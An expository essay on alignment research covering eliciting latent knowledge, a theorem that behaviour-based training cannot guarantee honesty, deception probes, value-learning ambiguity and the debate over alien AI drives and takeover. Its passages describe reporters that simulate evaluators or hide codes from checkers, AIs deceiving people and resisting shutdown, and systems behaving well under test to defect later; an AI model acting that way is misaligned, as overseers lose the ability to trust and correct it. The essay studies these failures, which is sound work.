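| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | Hide a code in the wording, or in answers that people can't check |
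| Require similar answers for similar internal states | Exploit the fact that similar states can describe very different situations |
| Train a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors | Switch to simulating humans when the predictor acquires a new way of predicting |

The proposal about similar states is to penalise a model whose answers change sharply between nearly identical situations. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera in one second, then tries again in half a second, then a quarter, until the movement fits between two frames. The world hardly differs between the last attempt visible on camera and the first that isn't, and the direct translator describes both in nearly the same way. The human simulator changes its answer from "stolen" to "safe". Designers could penalise such jumps if they could tell which situations are close together. But the predictor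 might store its knowledge as sentences, where inserting "not" barely changes the internal state but greatly changes the situation it describes.

Machine learning researchers often hope that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because each update is small. Training a series of reporters relies on this hope. With a simple predictor, direct translation may be the easiest way to answer. This can change when the predictor starts to use a second method. In the Game of Life, for example, it might begin by tracking cells and later start tracking gliders. The reporter then has to learn a second translation, and simulating a human may be easier.

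Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating. If so, the simulator can be modified extensively to pass an extra test and still be simpler and faster than a translator. Some counterexamples also assume that a reporter can hide information from people who check for it by encoding it efficiently in facts that the footage leaves open. ARC calls the existence of such a code a substantive further assumption.

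### The impossibility theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem with causal influence diagrams. These are Bayesian networks that also include variables for the decisions an agent makes and the utilities it tries to maximise. An arrow into a decision comes from a variable the agent can observe when it decides.

In one example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine, Y, affects all three measurements, so the system can make a good guess about it. The developers have no measurement of sunshine, so Y is latent for them. The diagram has no arrow from Y to the reward U because the developers' feedback can't depend on Y directly.

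Let D be the agent's answer to a question about Y. The two central definitions are

- *truthful*: D = Y
- *honest*: D is the value y with the highest P_A(Y = y | what the agent observes)

where P_A is the probability in the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts linesmen with 99% accuracy will sometimes make an honest call that is untrue. So will a referee who wrongly believes that his perfectly accurate linesmen have taken bribes. The first lacks information and the second has a bad model. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, honesty and truthfulness coincide for an agent that has enough information and a good enough model. Rewarding true answers would then reward honest ones.

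In practice, an evaluator decides which answers to reward. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that earns the maximum reward is dishonest. For example, the evaluator might always miss a certain trick with mirrors that occurs in 10 of 1,000 training videos. An honest agent that understands the trick would agree with the evaluator on 990 videos, while one that simulates the evaluator would agree on all 1,000. Random mistakes don't have this effect, because no agent can predict them.

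The main theorem covers an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Its proof is short:

1. Compare two goals, "give the true answer" and "give the answer that the evaluator believes". The evaluator is always right in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals there.
2. Take an agent that pursues the second goal competently in every situation. It does as well in training as any agent could.
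3. Suppose the training strategy is indifferent between agents that do this well, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Then it could produce this one.
4. In some situation outside training, the evaluator is wrong. The agent gives the evaluator's answer although its own model favours another, so it is dishonest.

Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. This is Goodman's argument with honesty in place of "green", and it depends mostly on step 3. Real training methods have an inductive bias, and a strong bias towards direct translation could make honest agents very common. The theorem gives no probability either way. No-free-lunch theorems are just as general, yet networks still learn to recognise cats in new photos. Researchers have seen that kind of generalisation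 many times, but they have much less evidence about how networks generalise to questions that people can't check.

The theorem explains why a well-designed reward isn't enough. Economists and statisticians know how to pay a forecaster so that honest forecasts earn the most, as long as someone later checks the outcome. But AI designers need a system to stay honest when nobody can check its answers and no reward follows.

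Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent's model has the same variables as the real environment, and that questions refer to them unambiguously. These assumptions exclude the ontology mismatch that worried Christiano and colleagues most. If an agent has discovered that its corridor has five squares instead of four, someone has to choose a translation before the agent can honestly say whether it is on "the third square". Until then, the definition of honesty doesn't apply, so the real problem is harder than the one in the theorem.

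### Telling the model who is judging

Some experiments give evidence about how often training produces a simulator of the evaluator. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite a 2023 experiment by Collin Burns and co-workers, who trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones. The strong models avoided some but not all of the weaker models' errors, whereas a perfect simulator would have copied them all. The strong models did better after extra training on unlabelled text related to the task, perhaps because this made the intended concept more prominent.

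Evaluation-Conditioned Training tries to remove the errors that remain. Developers describe the evaluator in each training prompt, so the model learns how the preferred answer depends on who is judging. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in the training prompts. Inoculation prompting also adds a sentence to training prompts, but developers drop it after training.

In one experiment, Harris and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on political texts written from four slanted viewpoints, two progressive and two conservative. Some copies of the model saw a label naming the viewpoint. They then tested the models on 1,350 new pairs of prompts from opposing sides, using the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training:

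| Training | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted texts, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted texts, labels shuffled | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted texts, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The correct labels restored a little under half of the even-handedness that the slanted texts had removed. Harris and colleagues treat the numbers only as evidence of the effect's direction, because an AI model did the grading and a related model had written the training texts.

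The other experiment is closer to the vault. A user gives an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and Qwen2.5-7B has to say whether it is right. If the user is wrong, the model earns 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measures how much the evaluator likes agreement. In training, s ranged evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, and some models saw a label giving its value. The test used a label for s = 0. The results are averages over nine training runs, with standard deviations:

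| Training | Wrongly agrees with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No labels | 47.9 ± 2.3% | 51.5 ± 2.8% |
| Labels shuffled | 47.6 ± 5.0% | 48.4 ± 5.6% |
| Correct labels | 21.6 ± 15.8% | 73.8 ± 19.3% |

About half of the users' answers were wrong, and the first column is apparently a share of all problems, so the original model accepted nearly every wrong answer. The average value of s in training was exactly 1, so without labels, "check the sum" and "always agree" earned the same average reward, and the model kept its original habit of agreeing. With labels, checking the sum earned more reward whenever s was below 1, which was half the time. The test at s = 0 continued a pattern that the model had already seen, but three of the nine runs failed to learn it.

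Entrants for the ARC prize had similarly proposed training on a series of increasingly careful evaluators and hoping that the model extrapolates to the truth. ARC objected that the model could instead learn to simulate a later evaluator that is more careful but still fallible. If the training data carry labels for the evaluators, the model may learn what each real label goes with and behave unpredictably when given a label that no real evaluator could have produced. Harris and colleagues, who also discuss this danger, expect the model to take the description at least partly at face value, but say they are uncertain. Their experiments can't settle the question because they use one-digit sums, which anyone can check, whereas the difficult labels are those for an evaluator who knows things that no person does.

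### Reading the answer from the activations

The impossibility theorem concerns strategies that depend only on behaviour, so researchers have also looked for truth inside the network. In 2022 Burns and co-workers searched for it without using any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A linear probe reads the model's activations for each statement and gives it a probability, p⁺ or p⁻. Training minimises

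[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from giving 50% to everything. The formula doesn't use human opinions, so it doesn't directly favour a human simulator.

Unfortunately, nothing in it favours truth either. Farquhar and co-workers showed in 2023 that arbitrary features satisfy the same test. To see why, take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as mentioning a diamond. Let p⁺ be 1 and p⁻ be 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the others. Both terms are then zero for every question:

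| Rule for calling "yes" the right answer | Adds up to 1? | Always confident? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is true | yes | yes |
| "Yes" is false | yes | yes |
| People would say "yes" | yes | yes |
| The question mentions a diamond | yes | yes |
| "Yes" is true before a date T and false afterwards | yes | yes |

The last rule is to truth what grue is to green. So whether the probe finds truth depends on which of these properties is easiest to read linearly from the network's activations. Consistency is necessary for truth but, as Christiano and colleagues had expected, not sufficient.

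Probes trained with labels avoid the irrelevant properties. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that most studies find a roughly linear representation of truth, and reports that probes generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) describes a replication of Goldowsky-Dill and co-workers' deception probe, which reads activations at layer 22 of the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3. On role-played conversations, the probe scored a deceptive response higher than an honest one 96.3% of the time. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, it caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses.

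Catching about 87% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging about 1% of honest ones is good for a simple linear probe, but how useful the probe is depends on how common deception is. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, then among 100,000 responses the probe would catch about 87 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

Labels also bring back the original ambiguity. Truth probes are trained on statements that people can classify, so "true" and "what people would call true" give the same labels. For its truthfulness probes, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* compared ten instructions and every layer of the models. Such a comparison, if it uses questions with known answers, can identify the most accurate probe but not which of the two rules it learned, because both are equally accurate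 on those questions. A decisive test would need facts that the model knows and the labellers don't, and someone else who can check them.

### Cheap truth

An objection from logic applies even if we could guarantee that a reporter translates and never simulates anyone. To translate, the reporter needs an interpretation, which assigns parts of the network to words like "diamond" and "vault". Training rewards any interpretation that makes the teacher's answers true when their words refer to the assigned parts, and a large network allows a great many interpretations.

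Suppose a network has a million yes-or-no features that behave like independent coin flips on the training questions. Each feature has a 1/2ⁿ chance of matching the answers to all n questions, so with 20 questions we would expect about one feature to match by accident. If the reporter can combine two features with "exclusive or", it has about 500 billion possible pairs, and it takes about 39 questions to reduce the expected number of accidental matches to one. With thousands of labeled questions, accidental matches are very unlikely.

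More labels don't help if the reporter can change its interpretation from question to question. Gödel's completeness theorem implies that any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a formal language for describing objects and their properties, is true under some interpretation, which we can construct from numbers. A reporter could learn a procedure that constructs an interpretation to fit whatever the teacher would say. Each of its answers would be a correct translation under some reading of the network, though not the intended one, and the reporter would behave exactly like a human simulator.

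The objection is weaker against a single simple dictionary that stays the same for every input, such as a linear probe. Researchers can also test such a dictionary by intervening, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello model, and an accidental match would be very unlikely to pass. But the test is weaker against a reporter that was trained to pass it. One prize entry proposed changing the predictor's state until the reporter gave a different answer, rerunning the later calculations, and checking whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that checks one part of the predictor for signs of interference. If it finds any, it decodes them as a description of the change and answers as a person would if told about that change.

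So the intended interpretation must come from something other than the teacher's answers about diamonds. One proposal is to train the reporter on the judgements of experts who study the insides of networks, starting with small parts of the predictor and working up to questions about the vault. The experts could begin while the predictor is still simple and follow each concept as it develops. "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers passed the name on, and a record of how a feature arose might fix its meaning in a similar way. Training on these judgements would favour a reporter that uses the predictor's structure, but it would also teach the reporter any systematic mistakes the experts make in reading that structure.

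## What ambiguous categories mean for value learning

An honest reporter could tell people whether the diamond is still in the vault. A system that acts on their behalf also has to know what they would want done about it. In value learning, a system infers what people value from data, such as their choices or their ratings of its answers, and nobody has to write the values down by hand. The worry that it will learn the wrong values and act on them rests on four premises:

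1. Data about what people approve of fit many different concepts of value.
2. The learner's inductive bias picks one of these concepts.
3. Human values draw boundaries that a system built only for prediction has no reason to find simple, so the bias is unlikely to pick the human concept.
4. A system that searches hard for the best plan tends to find the cases where its concept and ours differ.

If all four are true, a system could do very well in training and later carry out plans that people would reject.

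### What people approve of and what they value

Suppose an AI tries to learn your values by showing you pictures from possible worlds and asking you to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but none of the pictures shows it, so you rank that world as highly as a peaceful one. You rank another world low because its pictures include news photos of mass graves. The AI may conclude that you mind mass killings only when they appear in the news.

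Wentworth uses this example in *The Pointers Problem*. The AI's conclusion fits your rankings better than the truth does, because "no mass killing" would have predicted a low rank for the first world too. A human simulator fits its training labels for the same reason.

Wentworth's explanation is that people value things in their own model of the world, and most of these are latent variables. Your eyes receive only light, but you care whether other people are happy, including people you will never meet. In his simplified model, a perfectly rational person chooses the action a with the highest value of

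E[u(X) | a, what the person has observed]

where X stands for the variables in the person's model and u measures how much they value each state of X. The choice depends only on this expectation. If nothing you do affects a stranger's happiness, your choices reveal nothing about how much you care about it. De Font-Reaulx, in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalization problem: people care about much more than their actions can show, so an AI has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

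Better questions would help. The AI could point out the genocide and ask again, but only if it already treats the difference as important enough to mention. It could also ask you to rank its possible actions directly. You would then have to predict each action's consequences, and you might lack the concepts to do so, as a premodern thinker would if asked about genetic engineering.

Some of the things people value may not exist. If someone cares about the happiness of ghosts, an AI that adopts their model of the world will make bad predictions, and an AI with a better model will have nothing in it that the value applies to. Wentworth doesn't think every concept has this problem. Trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. But he considers it an open problem to say when a variable in a model corresponds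 to something in the world, and what it corresponds to.

### Goals and planning errors

Even if an AI knew exactly what a person would do in every situation, it would still have to separate the person's goals from their mistakes. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the AI can't do this from behaviour alone, and argue that favouring simpler explanations doesn't help.

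Take Maria, who always buys fruit instead of cake at the shop but eats cake whenever someone puts it in front of her at a party. Most people would say that she wants to eat healthily and sometimes gives in to temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R, which represents their goals, and a planner p, which turns goals into behaviour. A pair is compatible with the person if

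p(R) = π

where π is the person's policy, meaning what they do in each situation. At least five pairs are compatible with Maria:

| Goal (R) | How she turns it into choices (p) | What an assistant serving this goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Eat healthily | Chooses well, but gives in to food in front of her | Keep cake off the table |
| Eat unhealthily | Acts as someone with the opposite goal and a weakness for cake would | Ruin her diet |
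| Do exactly what she does | Always succeeds | Leave her choices alone |
| Avoid doing what she does | Always picks the worst option for her goal | Stop her from making her usual choices |
| None | Follows fixed habits whatever the goal | Anything, since no outcome is better than another |

All five pairs predict that she will choose fruit at the shop and cake at the party. Observing her more doesn't help, because each pair can reproduce her whole policy. An AI that doesn't know which goal is right also has no safe fallback, because whatever it does, its regret under some possible goal is at least half the largest possible regret.

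Occam's razor seems the natural way to rule out the strange accounts, but the argument against it is short:

1. Running the planner on the goal gives the policy, and this takes only a short program. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The last three accounts add almost nothing to the policy. "Follow these habits whatever the goal" is one example. They are therefore about as simple as any account can be.
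3. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and takes only a few extra symbols. So the account on which Maria wants to eat unhealthily is about as simple as the sensible one.

The sensible account also has to state which of Maria's choices are mistakes, and how serious they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that this makes it much more complex than the degenerate accounts. They point out that irrelevant numbers can affect what people will pay, that this effect is apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures. If describing her mistakes took 90 bits more than describing fixed habits, Solomonoff's prior would favour fixed habits by about 10²⁷ to 1. The result about reversed goals is more alarming, and it doesn't depend on this conjecture.

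Since complexity depends on the language, Armstrong and Mindermann assume one in which simple operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Ordinary programming languages meet this condition.

People work out each other's goals every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that to do this, people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. Designers can build in such assumptions, and they often assume that people are more likely to choose an option the more they value it, with random errors. This rules out the reversed goal, but a system built this way treats every regular habit as a preference. If it saw Maria eat cake at 50 parties, it would conclude that she wants cake at parties.

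A language model might get better assumptions from human writing, which is full of remarks like "I shouldn't have eaten that". Under the theorem, such remarks are just more behaviour, and someone who wanted the opposite of what they said could have made them. But assuming that people mostly mean what they say helps a model predict what they will write next, so a trained model has probably learned to make that assumption.

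### The dispute over simple functions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A popular version of the case relies on counting. Very many possible AIs would behave well in training, and most of them have goals their designers didn't intend, so designers should expect to get one of those.

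One critic in an online debate about the book objected that this inference fails even if its conclusion is true, because training doesn't pick a candidate at random. Networks favour simple functions, and separate training runs often give similar results. In 2018, for instance, Draxler and co-workers found that one can gradually change the parameters from one run into those from another while the loss stays low. The critic also asked how training a chatbot on ratings of its answers could work at all if the result were so unpredictable.

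Defenders of the book replied that a bias towards simple functions helps only if the intended values are the simplest ones that match the data. The CoinRun results fit this reply well, since the agents reliably learned the wrong goal.

A bias towards short rules steers networks away from haphazard ones, but it doesn't separate Maria's goal from its opposite any better than it separates green from grue. Simplicity is therefore a good reply to the claim that almost anything could come out of training, but it gives little reason to expect the intended values. Still, a regular mistake is easier to deal with than a random one, because researchers can reproduce it in a small model and then change the data.

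### Boundaries that depend on values

Gardeners easily sort weeds from other plants, but botany gives little reason to group dandelions with bindweed and leave out daisies, because the category depends on what gardeners want. Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* makes a similar claim about words like "right". A system that only predicts the world and prefers simple hypotheses will draw boundaries that are short to describe. Human values take a lot of information to specify, and high intelligence doesn't supply it, since a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal. The boundary of "right" looks simple to us only because we already have the values that determine it.

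Examples can supply the missing information, but Arbital describes how this can fail. Suppose 18 things matter to people and only 17 of them vary in the data. A rule that ignores the eighteenth fits the data perfectly. In ordinary photos, for instance, practically every smiling person is conscious, so a system that learned about happiness from them would have no reason to require consciousness. Arbital adds that value can drop steeply just outside the boundary, so a situation that gets 17 things right may be worth very little.

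A critic replying on the same page thinks this makes the problem harder only in proportion to the information in the concept, because a concept with more information requires more data. That seems right for anything that varies in the data, however rarely. If the eighteenth thing is absent from one example in a million, a million examples have about a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and three million have a 95% chance. But more examples don't help if it is never absent. The critic also doubts that learning a language requires finding categories that are simple for prediction, since a model learns "weed" from people who use the word.

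A more basic difficulty is that people haven't settled how "right" applies to unfamiliar cases. Arbital notes that working this out takes philosophical reasoning that nobody needs in order to tell blue from green. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* predicts that AI will change the world enough that people will have to extend their concepts to it. It also points out that people revise old judgements, for example when they decide that eating meat is wrong. A system could match everything people now say about "right" and still have no human answer to copy in such cases.

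### Choosing the best of many plans

A small disagreement about a concept matters much more if the system searches for the best plan. Imagine a system that considers only plans it classifies as safe, and suppose the designers would reject one in 1,000 of these. If the system picks one at random, the designers would accept it 99.9% of the time. That rate need not hold if the system instead generates 10,000 such plans and picks the one with the highest expected profit.

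On average, ten of the 10,000 plans are ones that the designers would reject. The chance that there are none is 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005%. If the disputed plans are always the most profitable, the system therefore almost never picks an acceptable one. The result depends heavily on that condition. These figures are an illustration, not a measurement, and the middle rows assume that profits follow a bell curve:

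| Average profit of disputed plans | Random plan is disputed | Best of 10,000 is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Same as other plans | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 standard deviation higher | 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 standard deviations higher | 0.1% | 30% |
| 3 standard deviations higher | 0.1% | 83% |
| Always higher than every other plan | 0.1% | 99.995% |

How often the system picks a disputed plan also depends on how many plans it compares. If disputed plans always beat undisputed ones but the system compares only 100 plans, it picks a disputed one about 10% of the time.

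There is some reason to expect disputed plans to advance a system's goal unusually well. Designers usually add a safety rule because breaking it would otherwise help the system achieve its goal, so a plan that breaks the rule in a way the system doesn't recognise gets the benefit without the penalty. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. For example, a system with a rule against lying might mislead its customers without saying anything false.

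Searching harder doesn't make mistakes more common if the system misclassifies plans because of a detail unrelated to profit, such as the language they are written in. Disputed plans also aren't always disastrous. The designers might reject a plan because it is rude or wastes money, but the argument for catastrophe depends on plans that are much worse.

### Will the system's concepts be alien?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce a tangle of strange drives that happen to lead to well-rewarded behaviour. They compare this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for having descendants but produced people who like sweet food and use contraception. A superintelligent system with such drives would pursue a world that is worthless by human standards. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people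 tend to die as a side effect.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to whether an AI's internal ontology will contain close counterparts of human concepts. He gives a probability of about 10–20% that it won't, and thinks a 99% probability of doom is reasonable in that case. Designers couldn't give the system human values, or even reliable instructions, because it would have no faithful way to represent what the words mean. It might protect "humans" and then replace them with something that needs fewer resources and still counts as human by its own standard. If human concepts do translate, and the translations are fairly short, giving the system values or instructions could work.

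Yudkowsky's reply under the post is less sweeping. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI. He expects an AI's concepts to match human ones less well when they concern possible actions, and least well when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the thinker's own workings. His example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand", since ease isn't a property of the environment and an AI may have nothing like human effort. He considers human values heavily reflective, and Wentworth agrees that many of them are, such as caring about one's own experiences and wanting some control over one's future.

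Another commenter argues that a good predictor would still represent human values, because treating people as pursuing goals is an efficient way to predict them. Representing even the ideals that people fail to state clearly would help, much as knowing the right answer helps a teacher predict students' mistakes. Researchers could then look for this representation inside the system, but having it wouldn't give the system a reason to adopt those values, and the commenter doesn't expect it to do so by default.

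Yudkowsky and Wentworth may disagree less about concepts than Wentworth suggests. Yudkowsky suspects that more of their disagreement is about whether machine learning can make an AI pursue an intended goal at all, even when the AI has a suitable concept. Wentworth replies that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this reliably either, but he hopes other methods will.

### Human text and systems that accept correction

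In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) takes the possibility of alien drives seriously but doubts that they lead to catastrophe as directly as the book claims. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic and speaks only for himself.

He first questions the comparison with evolution. Natural selection couldn't make our ancestors want reproductive success as such, because they had no concept of it. But language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human text before anyone trains them to be honest or helpful, so these concepts can shape their motivations. Anthropic similarly describes its assistants as characters played by a model that has learned to simulate many kinds of people. Emergent misalignment suggests that human characters shape how models generalise, but it also shows that training can select a villainous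 one.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that human text contains no examples of a real superintelligence. A model that becomes one must extrapolate how its character would behave at that level, and its inductive biases differ from those that would guide people as they grew wiser. A commenter points out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no examples to follow either. Most people would still prefer their own way of extrapolating to a machine's.

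Carlsmith's main objection is that imperfect generalisation matters only on certain inputs. Image classifiers make mistakes no person would make on altered photos, but they are still reliable enough for many uses, including on unfamiliar photos. Similarly, a strangely motivated AI causes a catastrophe only if it stops following instructions in situations where it could do serious harm, and its behaviour is then dangerous and not merely odd. He thinks the book shows that an AI's motivations will be imperfect somewhere, which is far from showing that either condition will be met.

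He illustrates this with two AIs, one motivated by honesty and the other by "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty keeps the first AI from deceiving people to gain power, schmonesty may well do the same for the second. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether some bizarre case counts as a lie and both be trustworthy. Schmonesty is a grue-like alternative to honesty, so the question is whether the two differ in the cases that matter.

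Carlsmith accepts that an AI which optimised the whole future for slightly wrong values could produce a worthless one. But he thinks designers should aim for a corrigible system, meaning one that follows instructions and accepts correction, including being shut down or retrained. Such a system uses a concept like honesty to reject certain actions rather than to find the most honest action possible. He compares this with recognising cats in unfamiliar photos, which probably requires a less exact concept than designing the most cat-like image possible.

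The table of 10,000 plans suggests a limit to this reply, because that system also used its concept of safety only as a filter. Searching for profit was enough to find the filter's mistakes whenever they increased profit. Carlsmith recognises the problem and adds others. If the system gives a rule too little weight, a large enough gain outweighs it. If the rule has absolute priority, the system may devote endless effort to avoiding tiny risks of breaking it. It might also obey the rule itself but build another AI that doesn't, or, like the diamond maximizer, change its model of the world so much that its old concept of lying no longer applies. He hopes that designers can reduce these risks by limiting the harmful options available to the system, and that moderately capable AIs will help to solve the rest before anyone builds a superintelligence. He still calls it extremely dangerous to rely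 on a superintelligence with alien drives.

### Evidence that would favour each side

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is a reply to the book. Despite the title, some of the disagreement seems testable, because the two sides make different predictions about systems that people can study safely.

Researchers could train several copies of a system on the same approval data and compare their judgements in unfamiliar situations. If the copies agree with each other and with people, this supports Carlsmith's view. If they disagree widely, the counting argument becomes more plausible. They might also agree with each other but differ from people, as the CoinRun agents did, which would mean the inductive bias is consistent but wrong.

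In his reply to Wentworth, Yudkowsky predicts that as models become more capable, their concepts of electrons will stay close to ours, while concepts like "easy to understand" or "accepts correction" will match less well. Wentworth's view implies a good match for most human concepts, even in very capable systems. To test these predictions, researchers would have to compare the concepts in unusual cases, since almost any two versions of a concept agree in ordinary cases.

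Carlsmith's argument depends on how much harm a slightly wrong concept does when a system optimises hard for it. Designers could test this by training models with deliberately altered versions of honesty, letting them search through many plans in a simulation, and seeing how the chosen plans go wrong. If small alterations regularly led to attempts to gain power or avoid shutdown, correctable systems would be nearly as fragile as those that optimise the whole future. Carlsmith says he has seen no good argument that they are that fragile. His position would be stronger if the failures were mostly odd or useless plans.

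The two sides also interpret AIs' past behaviour differently. By late 2025, Carlsmith had seen AIs deceive people and resist shutdown, but mostly in pursuit of goals that people could recognise, such as finishing a task. He had not seen one conclude in its private reasoning that it wanted an alien world and should therefore scheme to take over. He complains that pessimists treat every case of bad behaviour as evidence and ignore the good behaviour in between. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that superintelligent systems would constantly face situations unlike their training, so good behaviour before then is weak evidence of how they would act.

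Carlsmith thinks a determined tester could have offered our ancestors choices they had never faced during their evolution, and so discovered early on that they didn't value reproduction for its own sake. Designers can test an AI in the same way before it has dangerous options. This works only if the AI isn't deliberately behaving well during the test, because deliberate good behaviour would fit both the intended values and a plan to abandon them later.
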